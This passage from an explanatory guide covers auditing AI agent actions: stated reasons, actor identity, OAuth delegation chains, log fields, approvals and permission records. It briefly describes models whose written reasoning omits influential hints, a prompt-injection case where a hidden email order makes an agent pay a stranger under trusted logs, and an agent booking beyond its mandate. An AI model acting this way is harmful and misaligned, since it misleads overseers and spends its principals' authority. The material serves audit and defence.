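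Comparing a call with its stated reason can refute the reason but can't confirm it. In the database example, both reasons fit the same call, so the comparison would not reveal a false one. A replay could reveal it if the auditor removes "TNS" from the error message. An agent that was following its plan should still check the listener, while one that was reacting to the message should check it less often. Vispute and Kadam had not yet tested how accurate the recorded reasons are.

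### How much weight a stated reason deserves

A language model's written reasoning can leave out an input that changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. The models usually did not mention the hint in their reasoning, so an auditor who read only that reasoning would not have known that the hint affected the answer.

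Zheng and colleagues offered indirect evidence in 2026. They asked seven small open models to find the decisive step in a log, and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity as they read the log. For one model, the best prompt found the right step in 14% of the short logs, while the classifier found it in 48%. A model's answer can therefore leave out relevant information that the model has processed. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, so some of its advantage may come from that training. The experiment also concerned other agents' mistakes, not the models' reasons for their own actions.

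A stated reason is still a useful lead because it suggests which of 40 passages to remove first. It is more useful if the agent wrote it before acting, because it can't then have been made up to fit the result. A reason written beforehand is also part of the model's input when it computes the action, so the auditor can test it like any other input. She can replace "the customer sent a photo" with a different reason, replay the step and count how often the agent still pays. If the number of refunds hardly changes, the agent probably did not depend on that reason. The record should therefore keep stated reasons in a separate field, with the time of writing, and never copy them into the causation identifiers.

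## Who acted: a person, a service or an agent

An auditor can look for an agent's stated reason only if she knows that an agent acted. Suppose the record of the €240 refund contains just the account name `maria@shop.example.com`, which belongs to Maria in customer service. The auditor can't tell from the name whether Maria paid the refund herself, a program paid it under her account, or her AI assistant paid it while she was away.

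### Three kinds of actor

The actor in a record can be a person, a service or an agent. A person decides on an action and orders it directly, for instance by clicking a button. A service follows fixed rules, while an agent uses a model to choose its next action at run time.

The auditor classifies software as an agent if a different model output, with the same program and inputs, could have changed the action, its recipient or its amount. Otherwise, it is a service. For example, a program that emails a manager a model-written summary at 18:00 is a service, because the email goes to the same person at the same time whatever the summary contains.

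*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) makes a similar distinction. The paper, written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, defines agents by their ability to act on decisions that a model makes as it runs.

The test counts even some simple programs as agents. If a fraud filter blocks a payment whenever a model's score exceeds 0.9, it counts as an agent because a different score could have let the payment through. Few engineers would call the filter an agent, but the label does no harm because the auditor still needs the model version and its output. The test applies to each action separately, so the same program may act as an agent when it decides whether to pay and as a service when it sends the standard receipt.

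### Model, product, instance, session, sub-agent

A person has one identity, but operators can name an agent at several levels. The identifiers here are invented.

| Level | Example | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model | `model-k, build 2026-02-12` | Which decisions came from a model with a known defect |
| Product and version | `refund-agent 3.2` | Which instructions and tools the agent had, and whether an update changed its behaviour |
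| Running instance | `i-0417` | Which copy of the product acted, and with what configuration |
| Session | `s-5520` | Which conversation the agent was in, and so what it had read |
| Sub-agent | `i-0417/sub-2` | Which part of the task a helper carried out, and which agent started it |

Suppose the shop runs 40 copies of version 3.2, and one started with last year's refund limit. The model and product names are the same for all 40, so only the instance identifier identifies the faulty copy. A session identifier can't replace it, because one instance may serve many customers, and a long conversation may move to another instance after a crash. The record also needs the model's exact version, because providers often offer a general name that points to a newer model after each release.

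Many systems identify agents only by product. A single client identifier, the name under which software registers with a login server, can represent a platform running many agents at once (McGuinness, 2026). McGuinness's draft standard, *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, adds fields for the instance, platform, model and runtime environment, and a separate component attests to their values. The draft also defines how to name agents that start sub-agents.

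Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, doubts that everyone in a transaction needs all of this information. A hotel that takes a booking from an agent may need to know only that the agent has authority to book, and more detail could expose private information about the person behind it. The operator can keep every level in its own log and send the hotel an identifier that means nothing to outsiders. An auditor with access to both logs can still match their entries.

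The operator also has to record when sub-agents and other short-lived instances started and ended. A commentary in SC Media recommends recording who created each agent, what permissions it received, whether it started others and when it stopped.

### Delegation and impersonation

Agents usually act for someone else, called the principal. Under delegation, the agent acts for the principal under its own identity, so both are visible. Under impersonation, it uses the principal's identity, so only the principal is visible.

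*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues published in January 2020, describes how a program exchanges one access token for another. Suppose Maria asks a support agent to settle a complaint, and the support agent passes the payment to a refund agent.

1. The refund agent sends the login server a subject token, which represents Maria.
2. For delegation, it also sends an actor token, which represents the refund agent itself.
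3. The server checks what it has received and issues a new token for the payment system.

If the agent sends only the subject token, the new token typically names only Maria. The payment system then cannot distinguish the agent from Maria, and neither can an auditor who reads its log.

With delegation, the token might contain the following. It travels as three strings separated by dots, and the middle one decodes to this text.

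```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example.com",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "iat": 1772619300,
  "exp": 1772619600,
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "sub": "maria@shop.example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "support-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The shop's login server issued the token. |
| `aud` | The token is for the payment system, and other systems should reject it. |
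| `iat` | The server issued it at 10:15:00 UTC on 4 March 2026. The number counts seconds since the start of 1970. |
| `exp` | It expires at 10:20:00. |
| `scope` | It allows the creation of refunds. |
| `sub` | Maria is the principal. |
| Outer `act` | The refund agent is the current actor. |
| Inner `act` | The support agent acted earlier and passed the task on. |

The oldest actor is always the innermost. Under the standard, the payment system must consider only the top-level lines and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the request, and earlier actors are "informational only". If the company had banned the support agent at 09:00, a payment system that follows the standard would not refuse the refund for that reason.

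An auditor still has to check the inner actors. The token's third string is a signature, which proves that the login server issued the whole text and that nobody changed it, but not that the server verified the support agent's part. The chain may also be incomplete. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2020 standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain over several exchanges. The draft defines six alternative sets of rules, some of which disclose only part of the chain.

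Two servers that follow the 2020 standard can therefore produce different chains for the same events. One might drop the support agent at the next exchange. Another might list the refund agent twice because that agent exchanged its token twice. An auditor could mistake the two entries for two agents. The best protection is for each system to log the `sub` and `act` lines of every token it receives. The auditor can then check whether the support agent's log contains the handover.

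The `sub` line can also name only one principal, even if three employees give an agent instructions in a shared chat channel. South found no widely used protocol that supports agents with several principals. The operator can at least record whoever wrote the message that triggered each action as the principal, and list the other messages the agent relied on among the causes.

### Calls logged as the user's own

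South reports that systems often log an agent's call exactly as they log a call by the user, so nobody can later trace the action to the agent. The paper proposes delegation, in which the enforcement point that checks each request receives a token naming both the person and the agent, and records both in the log. The paper is an argument by specialists in digital identity and does not measure how common the problem is.

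*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Respondents could choose several answers when asked how their organisations represent an agent when it acts.

| How the agent appears | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
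| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

In the survey behind Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), only 32% of respondents said they could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The title leaves out the word "very". The other 68% include everyone who chose a weaker answer, and some of them may be able to tell the two apart fairly well.

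In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or the initiator, although only 25% agreed strongly. This is consistent with the low figure for telling agents from people, because if an agent uses Maria's account, the records lead to Maria without showing that an agent was involved.

Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions. It sells identity management for agents, so it had an interest in alarming results. The respondents also only gave opinions of their own systems, and were not asked to pick out an agent's actions in a log.

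### Remotely inserted transactions at the Post Office

The same gap existed long before AI agents and had serious consequences for people named in the records. The British Post Office used records from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, to prosecute sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, over missing money. The Post Office maintained for years that nobody outside a branch could change its accounts.

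In *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019), the High Court in London found that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, staff usually inserted them through a central server. These transactions were recorded with a counter number above 32, which no real counter had, so an expert could recognise them. But staff could also insert a transaction at the branch's own counter, which made it look as if someone in the branch had entered it.

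A sub-postmaster who denied making such a transaction had no record to support her. The court also found that software errors could cause false shortfalls, so remote insertion was only one possible explanation for missing money. The marker above 32 failed as evidence because one route bypassed it. An agent marker has the same weakness if the agent can also act through a person's account. The absence of the marker then does not prove that a person acted, and the auditor has to find out which other routes existed.

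### Actor fields in existing logs

CloudEvents has an extension called authcontext for identifying whoever triggered an event. Its field `authtype` has seven values: `app_user`, `user`, `service_account`, `api_key`, `system`, `unauthenticated` and `unknown`. None is for agents. An agent with its own account would appear as `service_account`, just as a nightly backup program would, and one that uses Maria's login would appear as a user. A producer could add an agent marker to the optional text field `authclaims`, but other companies' software wouldn't be programmed to check for it there.

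Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, uses a similar list for changes to its Firestore database. Its `unknown` type covers any principal that fits none of the others. The labels can also be misleading. In *Consistent and documented behavior*, a request about Firebase's `on*WithAuthContext` functions, a developer complains that a signed-in person's change appears as `api_key` and a program's change as `unknown`, although the identifiers beside them are correct. This is one developer's experience, but an auditor can easily check for the problem by making a few changes herself, having a program make others, and comparing the records.

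AWS CloudTrail, which logs activity in Amazon's cloud, has a `type` field that classifies the credentials behind a request. Software there usually works under a role, a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily, and its records have the type `AssumedRole` whether the software is an agent or a fixed script. CloudTrail can still record who started a chain of requests if an administrator requires a `sourceIdentity`, such as Maria's user name, which stays the same when the software moves from one role to another.

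Google Cloud's audit logs have no field for the kind of actor, so an auditor has to infer it from the form of the name, such as a service account's email address. If Maria uses a service account's identity, `principalEmail` contains the service account and `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` contains Maria. Google calls this impersonation, but the log keeps both identities, as it would with delegation.

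| Log or proposal | Kind of actor | Value for an agent | Who was behind the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudEvents authcontext | `authtype` | None | No separate field |
| AWS CloudTrail | `type`, based on credentials | None of its own | `sourceIdentity`, if set |
| Google Cloud audit logs | Inferred from the name | Only if the name reveals it | `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` |
| OAuth Entity Profiles (draft) | `sub_profile`, `client_profile` | `ai_agent` | The token's `sub` and `act` lines |

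The last row comes from *OAuth Entity Profiles* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The field `client_profile` classifies the software that requests a token, and `sub_profile` classifies whoever the token represents. *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens* lists the proposed values, which are `user`, `device`, `native_app`, `web_app`, `browser_app`, `service` and `ai_agent`. It also proposes a marker for each actor in a chain, so a token could show that Maria is a user and that both actors after her are agents.

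Engineers disagree about how much of this needs new standards. Kasselman (2026), in a draft on agent identity, argues that existing standards cover the core needs and that new work should concentrate on the gaps. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, sees one gap in the lack of a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to classify them. These drafts have no official standing yet. The April 2026 version of *OAuth Entity Profiles* expires on 17 October 2026 unless its editors renew it.

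Even if the IETF adopts the marker, the marker will describe the software rather than each action. A program marked `ai_agent` may send a receipt by a fixed rule, and an update may add a model to a program marked `service`. The event record should therefore have its own field for the kind of actor, set separately for each action.

### Proposer, approver and executor

One refund may involve an agent that proposes it, a supervisor who approves it and a payment program that carries it out. A log with a single actor field can record only one of them. An auditor who sees only the payment program can't tell who proposed or approved the refund, and one who sees only the supervisor may assume that she proposed it herself.

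European financial law has separated some of these roles since January 2018. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/590, an investment firm that reports a trade to its regulator must identify the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for executing it. If the firm also made the decision to buy or sell, the report must identify the person or algorithm responsible for that decision. A report may show that a fund manager chose the shares and an algorithm determined when to buy them. The firm must give each set of code or trading strategy its own designation and use it consistently.

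The reports have two limits as a model for agent records. They have no field for someone who only approved a decision. When several people or algorithms took part, the firm uses its own criteria to decide which had primary responsibility and names only that one, so an auditor can't see the others.

An event record can avoid both limits with three separate fields (the names are invented).

```json
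"principal": { "kind": "organisation", "id": "example-shop" },
"proposer": {
  "kind": "agent",
  "id": "refund-agent/3.2",
  "instance": "i-0417",
  "session": "s-5520"
},
"approver": {
  "kind": "person",
  "id": "employee/118",
  "approval": "ap-9031"
},
"executor": { "kind": "service", "id": "payment-system/8.1" },
"account_used": "svc-refunds"
```

The payment program is the actor in this record because it performed the payment. The proposal and the approval are separate events; the agent is the actor in the first and the employee is the actor in the second. If nobody approved the refund, the record should contain `"approver": "none"`, because an auditor could mistake a missing field for a fault in the log. Every role should also allow the value `unknown`. Otherwise, software will fill the field with a guess, usually the account owner.

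### An agent in a person's logged-in browser

Some agents click and type in a browser where a person has already logged in. The website then receives the agent's requests from that person's session and computer. South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish such an agent's actions from the user's.

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) points out that if an agent acts with a person's own credentials, no approval record, however detailed, can establish that the person approved the agent's action, because the agent could have clicked "approve" itself.

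The website should therefore record Maria's account in the account field and `unknown` as the kind of actor. If the agent's platform signs its web requests, as a proposal called Web Bot Auth describes, the website can also record which platform sent them. The signature doesn't identify the user or the agent instance, and a missing signature doesn't prove that a person was clicking. For an important payment, the website can ask Maria to confirm on her phone, provided the agent can't access it. If she confirms, the website can record her as the approver, but the proposer is still unknown.

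The agent's software has to record the rest, including Maria's instruction, each click and each moment when control passed between them. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, already requires records of such moments in cars that can stay in their lane without the driver's steering. The car must record when the system starts, when it stops and whether the driver stopped it with a switch, the steering wheel or a pedal. It must also record when the system asks the driver to take over. The request is a separate entry because the system keeps driving until the driver responds or an emergency stop begins.

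An investigator can use these entries to work out whether a person or the system was driving before a crash, but not which person, because the recorder does not identify the driver. A browser log needs to record both whether a person or the agent was in control and who the person was. If Maria takes the mouse at 10:14:50 and returns control at 10:15:20, she was in control when the refund went out at 10:15:07. If the agent asked her to take over at 10:14:50 but she didn't react until 10:15:20, the agent was still in control when the refund went out.

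### A person who approves 200 proposals an hour

At 200 proposals an hour, a supervisor has an average of 18 seconds for each one. South calls the likely result consent fatigue, in which people start approving requests by reflex. Many organisations rely on such approvals. In Baron's survey, 53% used human approval or review for high-impact or sensitive actions. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but had people review riskier actions, and 24% kept a person involved in most tasks.

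If the log names the supervisor as the actor, she seems to have decided on 1,600 refunds in an eight-hour shift. The record should name the agent as the proposer and her as the approver, and it should include the following information about the approval:

- the exact proposal on her screen, or its hash if the company stores the text elsewhere
- when the software displayed it and when she decided
- how many proposals her click covered
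- whether the software had already selected "approve".

Reece sets stricter conditions for approvals that another organisation has to rely on. The approval must apply to one specific action, including its amount, target and principal, and it must work only once. Without these conditions, an agent could obtain approval for €24 and use it for €240, or pay the same refund twice.

Reece also warns that such a record proves which presentation the software committed to, but not what the person saw or understood. The times help a little, because if the supervisor approved a four-page case after two seconds, she didn't read it. But taking a minute doesn't prove that she read it, since she may have been doing something else.

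The supervisor's rejections are better evidence. If a check of past cases found that about 2% of the agent's proposals were wrong, the auditor would expect about 32 wrong ones among 1,600. If the supervisor rejected three proposals, she stopped at most three of the wrong ones. The company can measure how many errors she catches directly by mixing in proposals it knows are wrong and counting how many she rejects, as long as it stops any she approves before payment. The log must mark these tests, or a later auditor will count them as real proposals.

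### A scheduled job that calls a model

Tom, an employee, writes a job that runs every night at 02:00. It selects customer accounts unused for two years, uses a model to estimate whether each customer is likely to return, and deletes the account if the answer is no. Tom leaves the company in June, but the job keeps running under his credentials. In August the log records him as having deleted 300 accounts in the middle of the night.

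The job selects the accounts as a service, because a fixed rule picks them. It deletes them as an agent, because a different answer from the model would have kept the account. If the model is unavailable one night and the job keeps every account by default, it acts as a service throughout. The record of each deletion should therefore contain the following:

- the deletion step of the job as both proposer and executor, with `agent` as its kind
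- the exact model version and the model's answer
- `none` as the approver
- the company as the principal, and the department responsible for the job
- the schedule entry that started the job, as the cause.

Tom should be named in the record of who created the schedule. If his manager approved the job in March, she should be named in a record of that approval, which the deletion record can link to. Putting her name in the deletion record's approver field would wrongly suggest that she approved the deletion of that particular customer's account. The department matters because someone has to answer for the job after Tom leaves. SC Media's commentary recommends that every agent have a human owner, but the owner's name will go out of date when staff change unless the company also records each change of owner.

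### A shared service account

Suppose five programs, one agent and two administrators all use the account `svc-refunds`, and the payment system's log contains only that name. An auditor who finds a suspicious refund can't tell from the log which of the eight issued it, and changing the password afterwards won't help her find out.

The simplest solution is to give every user of the shared account a separate identity. Some old systems accept only one account. For these, South suggests a gateway, a program that all requests must pass through. Each program, agent or person identifies itself to the gateway, which logs that identity and then forwards the request under the shared account. The gateway's record must contain the payment system's request number because, with 40 requests a second, the auditor couldn't match the gateway's log to the payment system's by time alone.

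The gateway is reliable evidence only if nobody can bypass it. If an administrator still has the old password, a refund may appear in the payment system's log without a matching entry at the gateway. The auditor then knows that the request bypassed the gateway, and she can check network addresses, working hours and login records to find out who made it. If the request came from the agent's server, the agent probably made it, but an administrator may have logged in to that server. The record should therefore keep `svc-refunds` as the account and `unknown` as the actor, and the auditor should put her conclusion and reasons in a separate note.

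## Which permissions were in force

Suppose the auditor has established that the refund agent paid the €240 refund on Maria's behalf. The auditor still has to find out whether the agent had permission, and "permission" can mean four things.

- The granted permission is what someone assigned to the actor, either directly or through a role such as "customer service".
- The effective permission is what remains after the system has combined every rule that applies. This is the permission in force at the moment of the action.
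- The exercised permission is the part that the actor used for this action.
- The mandate is what the principal asked or authorised the actor to do.

For the refund, they might look like this.

| Source | Content on 4 March |
|---|---|
| Role | Read orders, change addresses, pay refunds up to €500 |
| Token scope | Read orders, pay refunds |
| Rule for orders | No refunds on orders older than 90 days |
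| Effective permission | Read orders, pay refunds up to €500 on orders up to 90 days old |
| Exercised permission | Pay one refund of €240 on order 88213 |
| Mandate | Maria's message: "Refund the lamp if the photo shows damage" |

An auditor who saw only the agent's role would think it could have changed the customer's address that morning, even though its token did not allow this. If she saw only the permission the agent exercised, she wouldn't notice that it could have paid twice as much.

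### How rules combine

In the simplest systems, an actor's roles add up and everything else narrows the result:

effective = (role 1 ∪ role 2 ∪ …) ∩ token scope ∩ resource rules.

If the agent acts for Maria, the system may also limit it to Maria's own permissions or a subset of them. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial gateway whose credentials name both the person and the agent, so a company can give the agent fewer permissions than the person has.

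Other systems combine rules differently. In Amazon's cloud, a rule attached to either the user or the resource can be enough to allow a request within one account, but an explicit denial overrides both. XACML, an older standard language for access rules, lets the operator choose what happens when rules conflict. Suppose one rule allows refunds up to €500 and another refuses refunds to customers under investigation for fraud. The system refuses a €240 refund to such a customer if denials take priority, and pays it if grants do. An auditor who has both rules but not the order of priority can't tell which outcome was correct.

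### The mandate

An actor can have permission to do something it wasn't asked to do. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight and receives a business-class ticket that he can't cancel. The user, a booking agency and an airline each ran one of the three agents involved. Each agent may have had permission for everything it did, so a log of permissions wouldn't show which one departed from the request.

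| Within permissions? | Within mandate? | Example | What the auditor should examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent refunds the damaged lamp | Nothing further |
| Yes | No | The agent adds a €100 goodwill payment that nobody asked for | The agent, and whether its permissions were too broad |
| No | Yes | Maria asks for a €900 refund and the system pays it | The enforcement point, which should have refused |
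| No | No | The agent pays €900 to a stranger | Both the agent and the enforcement point |

A mandate is often a sentence open to interpretation, which is harder for software to check than a numeric limit. For example, "refund the lamp" may or may not include the delivery charge. The record should point to the exact message and include any limits that software derived from it, such as "at most €240, order 88213". The auditor can then see whether the agent exceeded the limits or the limits misstated the message.

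Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank has proposed a longer list of details to record for formal mandates, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. The record of each grant should include the principal, whoever made the grant, the actor, the permitted acts and their limits, and whether the grant is still valid. It should also show whether the actor may decide alone or only jointly, and whether it may pass the authority on. She rated governments as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but said the ability to check whether a specific action falls within an agent's authority is "to be built".

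Surapani and colleagues, whose review draws on 89 sources, came to a similar conclusion about agents that use tools. They require each consequential action to be traceable to a person, within the authority that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

### Capabilities and access lists

Most systems store permissions in access lists. Each list is attached to an object, such as a file, and records who may do what with it. When a program tries to open the file by name, the system identifies who is making the request and looks for that identity on the list.

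A capability, in the strict sense that Dennis and Van Horn introduced in 1966, is an unforgeable reference that both names a thing and permits its use, so the system doesn't need to check who holds it. Unix systems such as Linux have something close to this. When a program opens a file, the system checks the file's access list once and gives the program a number that refers to an entry in a table. Only the operating system can change the table, so the program can't gain access to another file by inventing a number. The program can pass its access to another program through the operating system, and it keeps that access even if someone later removes its user from the file's access list.

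| | Access list | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Where the permission is | With the thing | With the holder |
| What a request contains | The thing's name and the requester's identity | The capability |
| Easy to answer | Who can use this file? | What can this program use? |
| How to share access | Change the list | Pass on the capability |
| What a log shows without additions | Who asked | Which capability the request used, but not who held it |

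Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, as with a capability, but a scope such as `refunds:create` does not name a particular order, as a capability would. The agent chooses the order separately and can choose the wrong one.

Tokens also make it hard to verify that authority only shrinks as agents pass it on. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, points out that a token's scope is typically fixed when it is issued. Often only the issuer's own policy prevents a later agent from receiving more authority than an earlier one had, and a company that receives the token can't check this from the token.

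Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues described in 2014, solve part of this problem. A macaroon ends with a code that the issuer computes from the contents and a secret key. To add a restriction such as "only order 88213", the holder computes a new code from the old code and the restriction, and replaces the old code with the new one before passing the macaroon on. The recipient can add further restrictions but can't remove any, because nobody can work out the old code from the new one. However, checking a macaroon requires the secret key, so another company would still have to ask the issuer to check it.

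### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates programs into machine code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing file.

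1. A customer ran the compiler and gave the name of the billing file as the place for his debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in the directory and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its output over the billing data.

The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company. It should have used the customer's authority to write the debugging output and the company's to write the statistics. When it tried to open a file, it had no way to specify which authority to use, and the operating system accepted either.

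A log of the incident could accurately record that the compiler wrote to the billing file with permission and still mislead an auditor. To understand what went wrong, the auditor needs to know whose authority the compiler used and who chose the file. In this case, the compiler used the company's authority to write to a file that the customer had named.

If the operating system had used capabilities, the customer would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the output file. He had none for the billing file, so the attack would have failed.

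Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads, as a variant of the same problem. If a customer's email contains a hidden order to pay a stranger, an agent that obeys does so with the authority that Maria or the shop gave it. *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, by Zuplo, which sells software for managing access to APIs, quotes a similar scenario from the six agencies' guidance of May 2026. In that scenario, an agent with too many privileges acts under a trusted identity, and the resulting audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".

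Capabilities help less here than they would have at Tymshare, where the compiler's programmers could have written code that always used the customer's capability for the customer's output. An agent that holds one capability for the customer's order and another for the shop's general payouts chooses between them at run time, and the hidden text can influence that choice. The operator can avoid the problem by giving the agent only the capability for that order, unless the agent needs both. The record should therefore identify which authority the agent used and link to the text from which it took the recipient and the amount.

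### Horton: capabilities with names attached

A capability works for whoever holds it, so critics have long objected that a system based on capabilities can't hold anyone responsible. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) answers this objection with a protocol called Horton, which adds attribution without replacing capabilities with access lists. Horton places two small intermediary programs between any two parties, one on each side.

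1. The support agent holds a capability for the payment system. Its requests pass through an intermediary there that attributes them to the support agent.
2. The support agent wants to give the refund agent access. Its own intermediary asks the payment system for a capability meant for the refund agent.
3. The payment system logs the support agent's request, creates a new intermediary labelled "refund agent", and seals the new capability so that only the refund agent can open it.
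4. The refund agent opens it and sends a refund request, which the payment system attributes to the refund agent.

An auditor can now see which agent paid the refund and who introduced it to the payment system. If the refund agent misbehaves, the payment system can switch off that agent's intermediary without cutting off the support agent. The agents' code doesn't have to change, because the intermediaries do all the extra work.

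Horton attributes a request to whichever identity the intermediary represents. If the support agent keeps its own capability and forwards the refund agent's requests, the payment system will attribute them to the support agent. That is a reasonable default because the support agent chose to lend its access, but only the support agent's log could show that the requests came from the refund agent. An identity in Horton also doesn't have to belong to a known person or company, so the payment system has to establish separately who is behind "refund agent".

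### Snapshot, pointer or replay

An auditor who arrives in October can't look up March's permissions in the current settings. There are three ways to make them recoverable.

- A snapshot is a copy of the effective permissions inside each event record.
- A pointer is the version number or hash of a policy, meaning a set of access rules, that the operator stores elsewhere.
- Replay means starting from a known state and applying every recorded change up to the moment of the event.

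If a company logs a million events a day, a 4 KB snapshot in each record adds 4 GB a day, or about 1.5 TB a year. A 32-byte hash in each record adds 32 MB a day, or about 12 GB a year, and the company must also store one copy of every policy version. Replaying the change log adds nothing to the event records, but the log itself grows by 200 KB a day if administrators make 200 changes of 1 KB each.

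| Method | Added per day | Work for the auditor | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 4 GB | Read the record | The recorder copied the wrong settings, or omitted some |
| Pointer | 32 MB plus policies | Fetch the policy and the data it used, then evaluate it | Someone deleted the policy version or did not keep the data |
| Replay | 200 KB | Rebuild the state, then evaluate the rules | One missing change can make every later state wrong |

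A snapshot is easiest to use, but it should come from the component that made the decision. If the agent copies the limit from its own configuration and the payment system applies a different one, the snapshot shows a limit that nobody enforced. A snapshot alone also doesn't show why the limit was €500, so the auditor can't tell whether an authorised person set it.

Pointers to a policy version most often fail because the system also used other data to make the decision. Suppose policy version 57 allows refunds above €200 only if the person behind the agent belongs to the group "senior support". Maria belonged to the group in March, when her agent issued such a refund, but left it in June. In October the auditor fetches the unchanged version 57, evaluates it with the current group list and wrongly finds a breach. The record therefore also needs a pointer to the version of the group list that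 the system used. A pointer to "latest" is useless because its target changes with each update. The recorded versions of the policy and the group list must remain available for as long as the event records do.

Replay fails when someone changes permissions outside the normal route, for example by editing the database directly during an emergency. The change log has no entry for that change, so the rebuilt state is wrong from that moment on. Saving a full copy of the state every night limits the error, because the auditor can start from the last copy before the event. The copies also reveal unlogged changes, since replaying Tuesday's logged changes from Monday night's copy should produce Tuesday night's copy.

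Many events happen under identical permissions, so the company can store each distinct snapshot once and put its hash in the records. With 2,000 distinct snapshots a day, the snapshots take 8 MB and the hashes 32 MB, together a hundredth of the space needed for full copies. This is the best choice for most companies, provided they also keep a log of changes to explain how each set of permissions came about. They should test the snapshots every month by re-evaluating a hundred old decisions and comparing the results with the recorded ones.

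Under any of these methods, if an administrator corrects the record in October to say the limit had been €500 since March, the auditor should not use that entry to work out what the payment system enforced in March. As with Merrie's promotion, she needs to know when the database held each value.

### An Open Policy Agent decision log

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source program that evaluates access rules for other software. (Despite its name, it follows fixed rules and is not an agent in the sense used here.) The payment system sends OPA a description of the request and acts on the decision OPA returns. OPA can log each decision. For the refund, the entry might look like this:

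```json
{
  "labels": { "id": "opa-eu-3", "version": "1.4.2" },
  "decision_id": "4ca636c1-55e4-417a-b1d8-4aceb67960d1",
  "bundles": { "refunds": { "revision": "57" } },
  "path": "shop/refunds/allow",
  "input": {
    "actor": "refund-agent",
    "on_behalf_of": "maria@shop.example.com",
    "action": "refunds:create",
    "order": "88213",
    "amount": 240
  },
  "result": true,
  "requested_by": "10.0.4.17:51234",
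  "timestamp": "2026-03-04T10:15:06.900Z",
  "erased": ["/input/token"]
}
```

| Field | What it contains | Caution for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| `labels` | Which copy of OPA decided, and its version | Copies may have had different policies at the same moment |
| `decision_id` | An identifier for this decision | It connects to the refund only if the payment system also records it |
| `bundles` | The revision of each package of rules and data | The operator chooses the revision text and may reuse it |
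| `path` | Which rule OPA evaluated | A different rule may give a different answer |
| `input` | What the payment system told OPA | OPA does not verify it |
| `result` | OPA's answer | The payment system may have ignored it |
| `requested_by` | The network address that asked | This is the payment system, not the refund agent |
| `timestamp` | When OPA decided | The payment came later |
| `erased` | Which fields OPA removed before logging | The auditor knows that a token was present, but not its content |

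The `input` contains only the fields that the payment system sends. If it leaves out `on_behalf_of`, OPA can't check Maria's group and the log won't record whom the agent acted for.

OPA also uses data that doesn't appear in the entry, such as group lists held in its memory. The revision identifies the version of those lists only if they arrived in the same bundle as the rules. If another program updates them separately, the auditor has the same problem as with Maria's group. Some rules also fetch information from elsewhere during the evaluation. OPA can log this information in the `nd_builtin_cache` field, but only if the operator turns this on.

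The log may also have gaps. An operator can limit how many decisions OPA logs per second or how much it holds in memory while the log server is unavailable, and OPA drops entries beyond those limits. Operators can also set rules that exclude whole classes of decisions. For an audit, the payment system should therefore copy the `decision_id`, the answer and the revision into its own record of the refund. According to Help Net Security, Traefik's gateway combines these steps by querying the company's policy program about each tool call, enforcing the answer and recording the decision together with the policy, the person and the agent. This description comes from the vendor's announcement, which also says that the company still needs the application's own records to establish what happened after the gateway let a request through.

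### Zanzibar's consistency tokens

Large systems keep copies of their permission data in many places, and a copy may be out of date. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google deals with this in the system that checks permissions for services such as Drive and YouTube. The system stores permissions as short statements such as `doc:plan#viewer@group:finance#member`, which means that members of the finance group may view the document "plan".

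The paper focuses mainly on an error it calls the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add confidential text. If the server that handles Bob's next request still has the old list, Bob can read text Charlie added after Bob lost access. Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a zookie.

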